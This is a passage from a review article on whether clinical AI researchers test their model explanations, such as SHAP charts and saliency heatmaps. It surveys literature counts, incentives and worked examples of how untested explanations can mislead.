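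Other counts suggest that they did miss a lot. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as the 128. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be at least 3.3%. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that about 65 (11%) of their 617 papers, from only three conferences over roughly two years, claimed to include a user study. The true share for the field is therefore almost certainly well above 0.7%, although none of these counts suggests that testing with people is common.

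The count by Moshkovitz and colleagues has limits. The language model they used to read the papers recorded what the authors claimed, without assessing the quality of the tests. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, a sample too small to measure its error rate precisely. They also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. In a smaller check of papers from one computer vision conference and one language-processing conference, about a fifth claimed a user study, close to the share Nauta and colleagues found.

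Their results also depend heavily on the kind of test, since 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness. Many researchers had an obvious reason to run such experiments, as 77% of the papers proposed a new method. Researchers in this field do test explanations, but more often against the model than with the people meant to use them.

### The quality of user studies

Even when a paper reports a user study, readers may learn little about the explanation. Pičulin and colleagues conclude that most of the user studies they analysed fall short in areas such as reproducibility, discussion of limitations, and comparison with a baseline or a placebo explanation. They also consider most of them too far removed from real users and real conditions.

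For the sepsis model, the baseline would be a group of nurses who see the risk without the chart. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about the model, such as a bar chart with its bars assigned to inputs at random. If nurses did equally well with the real chart and the random one, any benefit could not come from what the real chart showed about the model. The nurses might have paid more attention because there was a chart on the screen.

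Suh and colleagues noticed similar problems in the 128 papers they counted as validated. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. In many of the evaluations, participants were only asked whether they found the method explainable, or they compared it with a clearly worse alternative. The 0.7% figure includes all of these papers, so it could overstate how many papers have good user studies even if it misses some user studies.

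### Why the figures differ

| Review | Papers covered | What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 cancer imaging studies with a focus on explainability | Any validation of the explanation, including expert approval | 52% |
| Suleiman and colleagues | 169 studies of AI for kidney disease | Any explanation method | 9.5% |
| | The 16 studies with an explanation method | Comprehensive validation with clinicians | None |
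| Brak and colleagues | 213 machine-learning studies of brain tumours on MRI | Any explanation method | 18.8% |
| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | 82 healthcare papers that evaluated explanations with users | How the researchers ran the evaluations | No rate of testing |
| Nauta and colleagues | About 300 AI conference papers | Evaluation with users | One in five |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers on explainable AI | Tests with people, among papers with certain words in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
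| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 machine-learning conference papers on explainability | Claims of a user study | 11% |
| | The same 617 papers | Claims of a faithfulness test | 56% |
| Pičulin and colleagues | 607 explainable AI papers with user studies | Quality of the user studies | No rate of testing |

Much of the variation comes from the denominator, the group of papers that a percentage refers to. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 papers on sepsis models, 200 include an explanation. Explainability is a main theme in 100 of these, and 50 of those 100 test the explanation. In the other 100, the explanation is a single chart near the end, and only 10 test it. Tested explanations therefore appear in 6% of all the papers, 30% of those with an explanation and 50% of those that focus on explainability. A keyword search that found only 12 of the 60 tests would reduce the 30% figure to 6%.

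The criticism of checkbox use concerns the 200 papers that include an explanation, and none of the reviews gives a good estimate of how often those explanations are tested. Fotopoulos and colleagues excluded studies that mentioned explainability only superficially, which seem the most likely to add a chart as a formality. Their figure of 48% without validation may therefore be too low for cancer imaging as a whole. The kidney disease review includes such papers but found only 16 with any explanation. The brain tumour review did not count tests, so its 18.8% cannot be used to estimate how many of the 40 explanations were sound.

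A better count would start with a random sample of clinical prediction papers. Reviewers would read in full each paper that included an explanation and record separately whether the researchers had tested its faithfulness, asked experts for their opinion of it, or compared people's decisions with and without it. Separate records would distinguish a study that had only asked two radiologists for their opinion from one that had measured diagnostic errors.

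### What the counts say about the criticism

The counts support the claim that clinical researchers often publish explanations without testing them. In cancer imaging, about half of the studies reported no validation, even though the reviewers had selected studies with an interest in explainability and accepted an expert's opinion as a test. Most of the rest relied on such opinions. The evidence for other specialties is thinner, and the 82 user studies in healthcare show that some researchers do run tests. The reviews also did not examine whether others had already tested the same methods on similar models.

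These findings are weaker evidence that researchers plan their explanations too late. Fotopoulos and colleagues concluded that researchers typically added explanations after finishing the model and rarely used validation results to change it. But the 305 studies with post-hoc explanations do not by themselves show poor planning. A team could have chosen an explanation's purpose and users a year before producing it, and the published paper might not mention this. Reviewers would have to compare papers with their protocols to find out.

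The same review found that early studies tended to give vague goals, such as improving interpretability. More recent ones increasingly name a specific purpose, such as letting radiologists check that the model has located the tumour correctly, or matching its output to the standard categories for reporting breast scans. This is a sign of improvement because a specific purpose gives researchers something to test, although stating one does not prove that they planned ahead.

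The counts provide little evidence for or against the claim about rewards. Researchers might skip a test because journals do not ask for one, because user studies are slow and expensive, or because they do not know how to check an explanation's quality, a difficulty that 15 of the 34 practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues reported. Most of the studies in the kidney disease and brain tumour reviews had no explanation, so researchers can publish without one. An explanation might still improve a paper's chances of publication, but the reviews covered only published work, and measuring that advantage would also require data on rejected manuscripts.

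## Why researchers work this way

Researchers who publish an untested explanation may be saving time or money, trying to publish more papers, or giving reviewers what they seem to want. They may also not know how to test it well. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and some of the most striking figures come from studies that did not record whether a paper contained an explanation.

### Convenience

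In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 respondents (52.9%) said they chose an explanation method because it was easy to implement or well documented. This was the most common reason, followed by popularity (47.1%) and rigorous research backing (29.4%). Respondents could give several reasons.

SHAP is easy to use and popular. A researcher can install a free software library, give it the finished model and the patients' data, and get a publishable chart with a few lines of code. Researchers also have plenty of examples to copy, at least in cardiac surgery, where *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* describes SHAP as "now routinely reported". Popularity is a defensible reason to choose a method, since readers already know what the chart looks like and other teams can rerun the same software, but it does not show that the chart is faithful to the particular model.

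Convenience may also lead researchers to choose an opaque model in the first place. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* (2024) argues that black boxes "offer good performance with minimal thoughtfulness". An interpretable model often takes more work, because someone has to decide which inputs to keep and how to combine them. Researchers have less reason to do that work if they can attach a SHAP chart to an opaque model instead. This argument is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured how often researchers choose opaque models for this reason.

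Respondents also reported how they had checked that their explanations were correct. Fifteen had compared them with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks, 12 had used a quantitative metric and 4 had run a user study. Eight had not checked, and 5 of them assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations.

These answers may not be typical of clinical researchers. Only about one in ten respondents worked mainly in healthcare or medicine, and people who liked explanation methods may have been more willing to take part.

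### The cost of a test

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because such studies are slower and more expensive than other tests. They call this anecdotal and give no figures, but a hypothetical study of the sepsis model gives some idea of the cost.

Suppose nurses make the right decision for 60% of patients when they see only the risk, and the team wants to be able to detect an improvement to 70% with the bar chart. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the standard formula gives the number of decisions needed with the chart, and the same number without it:

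(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The study therefore needs 706 decisions, and somewhat more in practice because one nurse's decisions tend to resemble each other. Forty nurses judging 20 patients each would make 800. A group of 40 is close to the average size in the healthcare user studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed.

At three minutes per patient, each nurse would spend an hour on the task. Paying all 40 nurses $60 an hour would cost $2,400, which is small for a research project. The preparation would be a larger burden, because the team would have to obtain ethics approval, find 40 nurses who can spare an hour between shifts, and assemble 20 cases for which experts agree on the right decision. The team can make a SHAP chart in an afternoon, but this preparation could easily take months.

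Cost is therefore a good explanation for the shortage of user studies, but not for why researchers skip tests that need no participants. The team could replace the woman's lactate value with an ordinary one in a few minutes and see whether her predicted risk falls. It could also run the stability test from *Ten key considerations*, which a computer could finish within a day if each of the 1,000 repetitions took a minute. Larger models would take longer, and 10 of the 34 survey respondents had struggled with computing resources or data even when producing their explanations. But a typical model that uses a few dozen laboratory values would need little computing time.

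A test that finds a fault can also create more work for researchers. A team that discovers its chart is unstable has to remove the figure, rewrite the discussion or start again with another model. The hospital that might have used the chart benefits, but the team's paper is later and less tidy.

### More papers from the same data

Any extra step matters more to researchers trying to produce many papers quickly. The extreme case is the formulaic study, which applies a fixed template to a public dataset and changes little except the condition studied. Several teams have recently tried to count such papers.

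Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, searched OpenAlex, a large index of scholarly work, for papers that mentioned any of 36 health data sources in the title or abstract. For nine of the sources, the number of papers had grown well beyond its earlier trend. The nine include MIMIC, the intensive care database behind the *E. coli* study, as well as the UK Biobank and NHANES, a US survey of health and nutrition. Their combined total rose from 7,655 papers in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025.

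Some of that growth would have happened anyway. To estimate how much, Spick and colleagues used ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), a method that extends a series of past figures into the future. They fitted it to the years 2014 to 2022, before AI writing tools could have had much effect, and forecast 2023 to 2025. In yearly terms, the version they used works like this:

change this year = φ × change last year + θ × last year's forecast error + this year's error

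φ is the share of last year's growth that carries over, and θ adjusts for how far last year's count differed from its forecast. The method estimates both from past figures. This year's error is unknown in advance, so the forecast sets it to zero.

For example, if a database has 1,000 papers in 2021 and 1,100 in 2022, φ is 0.8 and there is no forecast error to adjust for, the forecast growth is 80 papers in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 51 in 2025. The expected count for 2025 is then 1,295. If 2,000 papers appear that year, the excess is 705.

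For the nine real data sources, the excess in 2025 was 11,577 papers, about half of the total. Titles had also become more alike. The share of MIMIC titles containing "mortality", for instance, rose from 18% to 31%. Papers on the nine sources grew threefold over the same three years, while papers mentioning genomics, the researchers' control, grew 1.4-fold and their titles changed little.

An excess paper can still be a good one. Nine years is a short baseline for a forecast, and a dataset can attract more researchers for good reasons, such as the UK Biobank's release of new data during this period. Spick and colleagues looked at trends and did not assess individual papers. They also could not distinguish paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale, from individual researchers writing faster with a language model.

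In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) examined individual papers and found 341 that used NHANES to link a single factor, such as vitamin D, to a single health condition. About four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Free software libraries that download and prepare NHANES data make such papers quick to produce.

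Twenty-eight of the papers each reported a statistically significant result from a different study of depression. If enough researchers test enough factors, a few such results will occur by chance, but each team reported its own result without accounting for the other tests. When Suchak and colleagues applied a stricter standard that allows for all 28 tests, only 13 results remained significant.

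*A critical review of clinical prediction models in oncology*, a 2026 preprint by Collins, Dhiman and Tsegaye, examined 436 studies from 2023 that built prediction models with SEER, a US cancer registry. These studies are closer to the ones that critics of checkbox explanations have in mind. Only 3% of the studies mentioned a study protocol, and 87% did not discuss whether SEER was suitable for their purpose. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote 94% of the studies. Of those, 6% named a clinical setting for the model and 3% named a country where doctors should use it. A model with no intended setting has no intended users, so it is hard to see how anyone could have planned to test its explanation with them.

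The SEER papers also show that this way of working predates current AI writing tools. Their number grew from 37 in 2016 to more than 700 in 2023. Yet SEER is not among the nine sources that Spick and colleagues identified, and the number of papers mentioning it grew only 1.1-fold between 2022 and 2025. One likely reason is that much of the growth came before 2023, so the forecast treated it as part of the existing trend. Because their method looks for departures from that trend, it can miss formulaic work that was already routine.

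None of these three studies measured the use of SHAP or any other explanation method. The link between mass production and untested explanations is an inference, and parts of the evidence fit it poorly. Most of the NHANES papers calculated odds ratios for one factor at a time and had no complex model to explain. Researchers can evidently mass-produce prediction papers without SHAP, too. The SEER papers usually used Cox regression, a weighted sum that estimates how soon an event will occur. About 77% presented the model as a nomogram, a printed chart on which a doctor adds up points to find a patient's risk.

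The inference is more plausible for MIMIC. The *E. coli* study and the study of sepsis after bleeding around the brain both used MIMIC data and followed much the same steps. But two examples are not enough to establish that a template exists, and their resemblance alone does not make either paper poor work. A better test would be to count how many MIMIC prediction papers, in random samples from 2022 and 2025, included a SHAP chart and how many tested it.

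### Careers

The large number of papers is usually explained by researchers' need to publish to advance their careers. Collins and colleagues write that many of the SEER studies show signs of being done only to improve a résumé. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) reports that paper mills sell to students, scientists and physicians under pressure to advance.

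The pattern of authorship is consistent with this. In the nine data sources, the number of papers from China grew 4.2-fold between 2022 and 2025, compared with 1.9-fold elsewhere, and Spick and colleagues point to the different incentives researchers there face. But the pressure to publish is not confined to one country. The rapid growth in papers using TriNetX, a commercial network of hospital records, came mostly from the United States, where many were conference papers from medical schools.

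Still, these researchers inferred motives from what people published, and none of them asked authors why they had written a paper. A doctor who needs publications for a promotion may also care about the subject. Career pressure could explain why someone writes a quick paper, but it would explain the SHAP chart only if the chart helped the paper get published.

### What reviewers ask for

Reviewers could discourage untested explanations by asking for evidence that the explanations are correct. The limited evidence on reviews of prediction model papers suggests that many reviewers do not look closely at methods of any kind. *Peer review of prediction model studies in oncology needs improvement* (Ma, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2025) examined the published reviews of cancer prediction papers that appeared in BioMed Central journals in 2021. The median review was 243 words long. About two-thirds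 of the reviews focused on presentation, 38.5% assessed the statistical methods and 19.2% suggested changes to them. No reviewer checked whether a paper had followed a reporting guideline.

These papers used regression, and the researchers did not look for comments about explanations. Reviewers who seldom question a model's statistics seem unlikely to ask whether its SHAP chart is faithful, but this too is an inference. Reviews can also be short and superficial outside prediction modelling, as *Peer review reports of randomized controlled trials in oncology* (Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues, 2025) found for cancer trials. The volume of submissions probably worsens the problem. *More science friction for less science fiction* (Byrne and Stender, 2025) mentions reports that papers using NHANES have overwhelmed some journals' processes.

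At least one reviewer has asked for SHAP plots, as shown in BMJ Open's *Peer Review History* (2025) for a paper about distinguishing malignant from benign thyroid nodules. The researchers had ranked the inputs by importance, and the reviewer asked them to add SHAP plots because these also show the direction of each association. That is a sensible reason, but the reviewer did not ask for any check that the plots would be accurate. The researchers declined to add the plots, promised to use SHAP in future work, and received a recommendation to publish.

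The other reviewer had asked for a statistical test of whether the chosen model outperformed the runner-up. The researchers did not run one. They defended their choice partly by saying the model was more interpretable, citing a SHAP analysis in "Figure [Z]", a placeholder that nobody had filled in. In the same letter, they had said that they chose not to use SHAP. Neither reviewer seems to have objected to the contradiction.

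One file cannot show how common such requests are. The journal publishes reviews only for papers it accepts, so its files also can't show whether refusing a request for SHAP ever leads to rejection.

A broader summary gives the critics less support. *Reporting and Methodological Observations on Prognostic and Diagnostic Machine Learning Studies* (El Emam, Klement and Malin, 2023) lists the most common reviewer comments on prediction papers submitted to JMIR AI in 2022, including papers that were not accepted. Reviewers asked about missing data, the choice of algorithm, risk thresholds, and whether information from the test patients had leaked into training. The list includes no requests for explanations or for tests of them. It covers one journal in its first year, and the editors gave no counts, but it suggests that researchers may add SHAP charts without much prompting from reviewers.

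Researchers might include a chart explaining their model because they expect it to help their paper. *Ten key considerations*, for example, says that the reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI requires "transparent explanation". Even if the guideline doesn't require a chart, an author who reads this advice has a reason to include one before a reviewer asks.

Whether a SHAP chart helps a paper get accepted is unknown. The closest evidence is *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and Heo, 2025), which studied more than 28,000 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that papers with clearer writing and more balanced visual presentation were more likely to be accepted. A SHAP chart can make a paper look better, but the link between presentation and acceptance may exist only because careful researchers write better papers and draw better figures. Reviewers at medical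 journals may also have different priorities from those at ICLR. A direct study would compare acceptance rates for clinical papers of similar quality with and without explanations.

### Developers and clinicians

Even researchers under no pressure to publish may skip testing a model with clinicians because they judge it by other standards. Mingels (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use a system's output and act on it within their existing work. The AI experts focused more on technical characteristics and performance measures.

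A developer with those priorities could consider the sepsis model finished once it had a high AUC and a SHAP chart. The chart describes the model, but a nurse can't learn from it whether a 30% risk means calling a doctor now or measuring lactate again in an hour. The developer would have to study how nurses work to find out whether the chart helps them make that decision, and may see that as somebody else's job.

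This division is not absolute, and sixteen interviews are not enough to establish how widespread it is. A SHAP chart gives no instructions, but it provides part of what the clinicians interviewed by Tonekaboni and colleagues asked for.

The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests a more charitable reason for skipping user tests. Respondents most often intended their explanations for other machine-learning researchers and practitioners (21 of 34), ahead of experts in other fields (17). Someone who uses SHAP to look for errors in a model doesn't need a trial with nurses. That reason no longer applies if a paper later presents the same chart as a tool for clinicians. Twenty respondents also named enhancing trust as a goal, and an attractive chart can increase trust even if it is wrong.

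### Missing methods or missing motives

Moshkovitz and colleagues instead think tests are lacking mainly because the field has not agreed on what an explanation should do or how to tell whether it has done it. Not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was one of the two most common difficulties in their survey (15 of 34). Nine respondents were unsure how to choose a method's settings, and eight did not know which method to choose. Stronger incentives alone would not have given these people the knowledge they lacked.

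Even faithfulness, which has a fairly clear definition, is hard to test. Suppose the sepsis chart ranks lactate first. One test is to replace lactate values with ordinary ones and check whether the model's predictions change. Another is to remove lactate from the data, retrain the model and check whether its accuracy falls. The chart could pass the first test and fail the second, because bicarbonate often drops when lactate rises, so the retrained model could rely on bicarbonate instead. A researcher who ran only the second test might wrongly discard the chart, even though the original model did depend on lactate.

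But disagreement about the best test is a weak reason to run none. In this example, the first test checks whether this model's output depends on lactate, which is what a reader of the chart would want to know. Checking whether the ranking holds under a new random split of the data is even less controversial. Readers would learn more from either result than from a chart alone, provided the researchers explained what the test measured.

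The cancer papers also suggest that agreed methods are not enough. Prediction research has had reporting guidelines for years, yet only 13% of the SEER studies adhered to one, and none of the reviewers in Ma and colleagues' study checked for adherence. The SEER studies may have been done with unusually little care, so more conscientious teams might well adopt a standard test for explanations if one existed. But a standard would probably change little for researchers who want another paper with as little work as possible, unless a journal enforced it.

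The two explanations also reinforce each other. Reviewers can't easily demand a test if nobody agrees on which test to use, and researchers have little reason to develop or learn one that no reviewer demands. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right.

An experiment could help show whether researchers skip these tests because they lack methods or because they lack incentives. A journal could give a ready-made program for testing SHAP charts to two groups of researchers whose papers include them, and require only the second group to report the results. If most of the first group ran the tests voluntarily, the main obstacle was probably a lack of methods. If only the second group did, incentives would be the better explanation.

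## How an untested explanation can mislead

A SHAP chart can be calculated correctly and still mislead readers about what the model uses. Heatmaps and written explanations have other problems, and several teams have run experiments to measure how serious they are.

### Two markers that always agree

The sharing rule behind SHAP is called the Shapley value. It adds the players of a game one at a time, notes how much each changes the joint payoff on joining, and averages the results over every possible order. For a clinical model, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the prediction. Input i receives

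φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

- φᵢ (phi) is the attribution of input i, in the same units as the prediction.
- n is the number of inputs.
- S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of inputs in it. The sign Σ means adding up the results for all such sets.
- v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S, and v(S ∪ {i}) is its prediction when it has i as well.
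- An exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. By convention, 0! = 1.

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, it is ½ whether S is empty or contains the other input.

Suppose two blood markers, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 when normal and 1 when raised. They always agree, and both are raised in half of patients. Two models use them to estimate a risk:

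Model A: risk = 0.10 + 0.20x₁

Model B: risk = 0.10 + 0.10x₁ + 0.10x₂

Both models predict 0.30 for a patient with two raised markers and 0.20 on average. For each model, SHAP therefore divides 0.10 between the markers.

Calculating v(S) requires the model's prediction when a marker is missing. Most models cannot run with a blank, so the software fills in values for the missing marker and averages the predictions. It can draw these values from all patients regardless of the known marker, in which case half the values are raised. Or it can use the correlation between the markers and draw only from patients who match on the known marker, all of whom have the missing marker raised too.

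| | A, filled independently | B, filled independently | A, filled from the correlation | B, filled from the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with neither marker known | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| With marker 1 only | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| With marker 2 only | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| With both markers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attribution to marker 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
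| Attribution to marker 2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With independent filling, marker 1 raises model A's prediction by 0.10 whether it joins first or second, so it receives ½ × 0.10 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.10. Marker 2 changes nothing and receives 0. In model B, each marker adds 0.05 in either order.

When missing values are filled in using the correlation, marker 2 also receives 0.05 in model A, although model A's formula doesn't use it. A raised marker 2 implies a raised marker 1, so whichever marker joins first adds the full 0.10 and the other adds nothing. Model B gets identical attributions, so a reader could not tell the models apart from the chart. The difference would matter if a laboratory mistakenly reported a raised marker 2 as normal, because model A would still predict 0.30 while model B would drop to 0.20.

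Independent filling has a weakness too, because it gives the model inputs for patients who do not exist, with one raised marker and one normal one. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) points out that such combinations force a model to extrapolate to regions with little or no training data. Its predictions there may be strange, but they still count towards the chart.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of filling on real data from NHANES. The model predicted death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but did not use body mass index. Independent filling gave body mass index no credit, while filling from the correlation gave it some because it correlates with inputs the model does use.

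Chen and colleagues recommend independent filling for explaining a particular model and filling from the correlation for learning about the process behind the data. In a simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response to a drug, filling from the correlation identified more of the 40. It can also reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic its developers left out. But Chen and colleagues note that the original SHAP paper defined its values with the correlation and approximated them with independent filling. Readers of a clinical paper that reports only that it "used SHAP" may therefore be unsure what its numbers mean.

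Clinical data contain many overlapping inputs. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma*, describe a model of liver failure after surgery whose three leading SHAP inputs included both bilirubin and MELD, a liver score that itself contains bilirubin. They warn that explanations can be unstable when inputs overlap. SHAP may split bilirubin's influence between two bars, each of which understates it. Adding the bars for related inputs can help, as in the two-marker example, where the attributions sum to 0.10 in every column.

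*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful, stable across equally good models, and complete enough to order every pair. For example, a third model, 0.10 + 0.20x₂, fits every patient exactly as well as model A, yet a faithful ranking puts marker 2 first for this model and marker 1 first for A. In the paper's experiments, the order of two correlated inputs flipped at a rate of 0.479 with one version of SHAP and 0.337 with another, even though one input had a somewhat larger effect. A published ranking of such inputs may therefore reflect little more than chance in training.

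### Causes of the prediction and causes of the disease

Readers can easily mistake attributions for medical causes. *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from the UK research hub CHAI, gives the hypothetical example of a clinician who sees low blood pressure at the top of the explanation for a sepsis alert and concludes that sepsis lowered the patient's blood pressure.

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated a population in which they knew every cause of kidney disease. Smoking led to high blood pressure, which led to kidney disease. Age and diabetes also caused the disease. People with diabetes took insulin, which did not cause it. The researchers trained an XGBoost model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin but not diabetes. In 100,000 new patients, the model had an AUC of 0.80 and its predicted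 risks were well calibrated, meaning they matched how often the disease occurred.

The SHAP chart would nevertheless have misled anyone looking for causes. Insulin ranked first because it was a proxy for the missing diabetes diagnosis, and smoking ranked last because blood pressure already carried most of the same information. Older age appeared to lower the risk, although the researchers had programmed it to raise it.

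The result for age came from studying only hospital patients. Old age and kidney disease both made admission more likely, so a young person in hospital probably had some other reason to be there, often kidney disease. A similar effect might explain why sedatives appeared to lower the risk of infection in the *E. coli* study, since all of its patients were ill enough for intensive care. Patients who were not sedated may have been more likely to be there because of an infection.

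In the simulation, the SHAP chart correctly showed the patterns the model had learned. A doctor who read the chart as showing causes might stop a patient's insulin, which would not protect the kidneys and could do serious harm. A reviewer who used the chart to check the model's plausibility could wrongly reject it because age shifted its predictions in the "wrong" direction, even though the model worked well in hospital patients.

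An interpretable model would not remove this problem. Carriero and colleagues point out that the weights in an ordinary regression do not generally measure causes either. Some newer methods, such as *cc-Shapley* (2026), add causal information to the calculation. But these methods need a diagram of how the relevant variables affect one another, which researchers rarely have for a clinical prediction model.

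CHAI offers a modest defence of explanations as descriptions of the model that can help clinicians decide how far to trust it. In one example, a model correctly classifies a brain scan as showing a tumour, but the explanation highlights the patient's eyeball. Nobody would conclude that the eyeball caused the cancer, but the heatmap is useful because it shows that the model was right for the wrong reason.

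### Methods that disagree

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues coined the term "disagreement problem" for conflicts between explanations of the same prediction. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), they compared six explanation methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs identically, and 0 would mean that their rankings were unrelated.

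The problem also occurs in clinical models. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, used records from two Australian hospitals to predict which adults would deteriorate within eight hours and which children would return to hospital within 30 days. They applied SHAP to an XGBoost model and a neural network, and also explained the network with Deep Taylor Decomposition, which traces an output backwards through the network's layers.

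The explanations agreed on the most important input for 84% of the deterioration predictions and 55% of the readmission predictions. They agreed on the top two, in either order, for only 20% and less than 1%, respectively. Some of this disagreement could be legitimate, because the models also differed and may have used the inputs differently. Comparing two methods on the same neural network avoids this problem. SHAP ranked an administrative input, such as length of stay, first for 13% of the correctly predicted deteriorations, while Deep Taylor Decomposition did so for 2.7%. A doctor deciding what to treat would learn little from length of stay, so the choice of method could determine whether the explanation was useful.

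Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, trained five algorithms on 615 people to tell healthy donors from patients at three stages of disease. For each algorithm and group, Alalawi compared the five inputs SHAP ranked highest with the five LIME ranked highest. The two lists shared between one and four inputs. With only 12 inputs to choose from, two random lists would share about 2.1 on average (5 × 5 ÷ 12), so the lowest overlaps were no better than chance. LIME is unstable partly because it draws new random variations of a patient on each run, which can change how it ranks the inputs.

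The same study offers some support for SHAP. The SHAP rankings from the three algorithms that combine decision trees had correlations of 0.923 to 0.958, so a hospital that switched from one of these models to another would have seen much the same ranking. But the algorithms work in similar ways and were trained on data from the same patients, with only 21 to 30 in each disease group, so the result may not hold for other models or larger datasets.

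Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually a mistake to ask which of two conflicting methods is correct, because they define importance differently. Model A's two sets of attributions, for example, are each correct under their own way of filling in missing values. This argument defends the methods well, but it is a weaker defence of papers that publish a chart without stating which definition of importance it uses. Sarpong and Commey want authors to report such choices with the chart. Even agreement between methods does not prove faithfulness, since methods that share an assumption can share its errors.

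### Heatmaps from a randomised network

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If researchers replace the weights with random numbers, the network can no longer recognize anything, so a heatmap that depended on what it had learned should change a great deal.

Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They took trained image classifiers and randomised the layers one after another, starting with those nearest the output. After each step they measured how similar the new heatmaps were to the originals. In a second experiment, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, passed the tests, as did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which produce sharper pictures, failed because their maps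 barely changed even when the upper layers were random.

The maps that failed looked convincing because they followed the outlines of objects in the image, much as an edge detector would. On a chest X-ray, such a map might trace the heart and ribs whether or not the network had learned anything about disease.

Arun and colleagues (2021) applied the test to chest X-ray models. Five of eight saliency methods failed it on a model for pneumothorax (collapsed lung), and two failed on a model for pneumonia. A method can therefore pass on one medical task and fail on another, which weakens the argument that borrowed methods need no new test.

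Later researchers questioned how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that some of the original failures came from the tasks, not the saliency methods. For instance, if the object always stands out in the same part of the image, maps from a trained and an untrained network may look alike even when the method works. Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the signal from the lower layers intact, so even a good map should change only partly. They also found that uninformative maps can pass easily. A map of pure noise, redrawn each time, would pass because it would look completely different after randomisation.

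Failing the test is still a reason to look more closely at a method, but passing it is only weak evidence that the method's explanations are faithful. Grad-CAM's pass in 2018 means that its maps depend on the trained weights, not that they mark the regions responsible for a diagnosis.

### Heatmaps that miss the abnormality

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) measured how well heatmaps from seven saliency methods located ten kinds of abnormality that radiologists had outlined. A separate group of radiologists did the same task as a benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the benchmark radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes.

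These results are a good reason not to use a heatmap to locate a lesion, but they are weaker evidence that the heatmaps were unfaithful. If a model recognizes a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful heatmap should mark the tube, not the lung. A comparison with radiologists' outlines would count that as an error.

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, found a way to separate the two problems. They studied six open-source models that answer questions about images, such as whether an X-ray shows a particular finding. They started with questions that a model answered correctly about X-rays on which experts had drawn a box around the finding. They used image editing to remove the finding from the box and kept only the cases in which the model changed its answer. They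 then edited the rest of the image and kept only the cases in which the answer stayed the same. In the remaining 3,940 cases, they had good evidence that the model had relied on the area in the box.

They then tested 11 explanation methods on these cases. Their main score was the area shared by the heatmap and the expert's box, divided by the total area covered by either. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, Grad-CAM averaged 34%, 9% and 20% on three datasets. Another method, gradient-weighted attention, marked almost the whole image and scored 39%, 8% and 23%. Marking the entire X-ray would therefore have scored higher than Grad-CAM on two of the three datasets.

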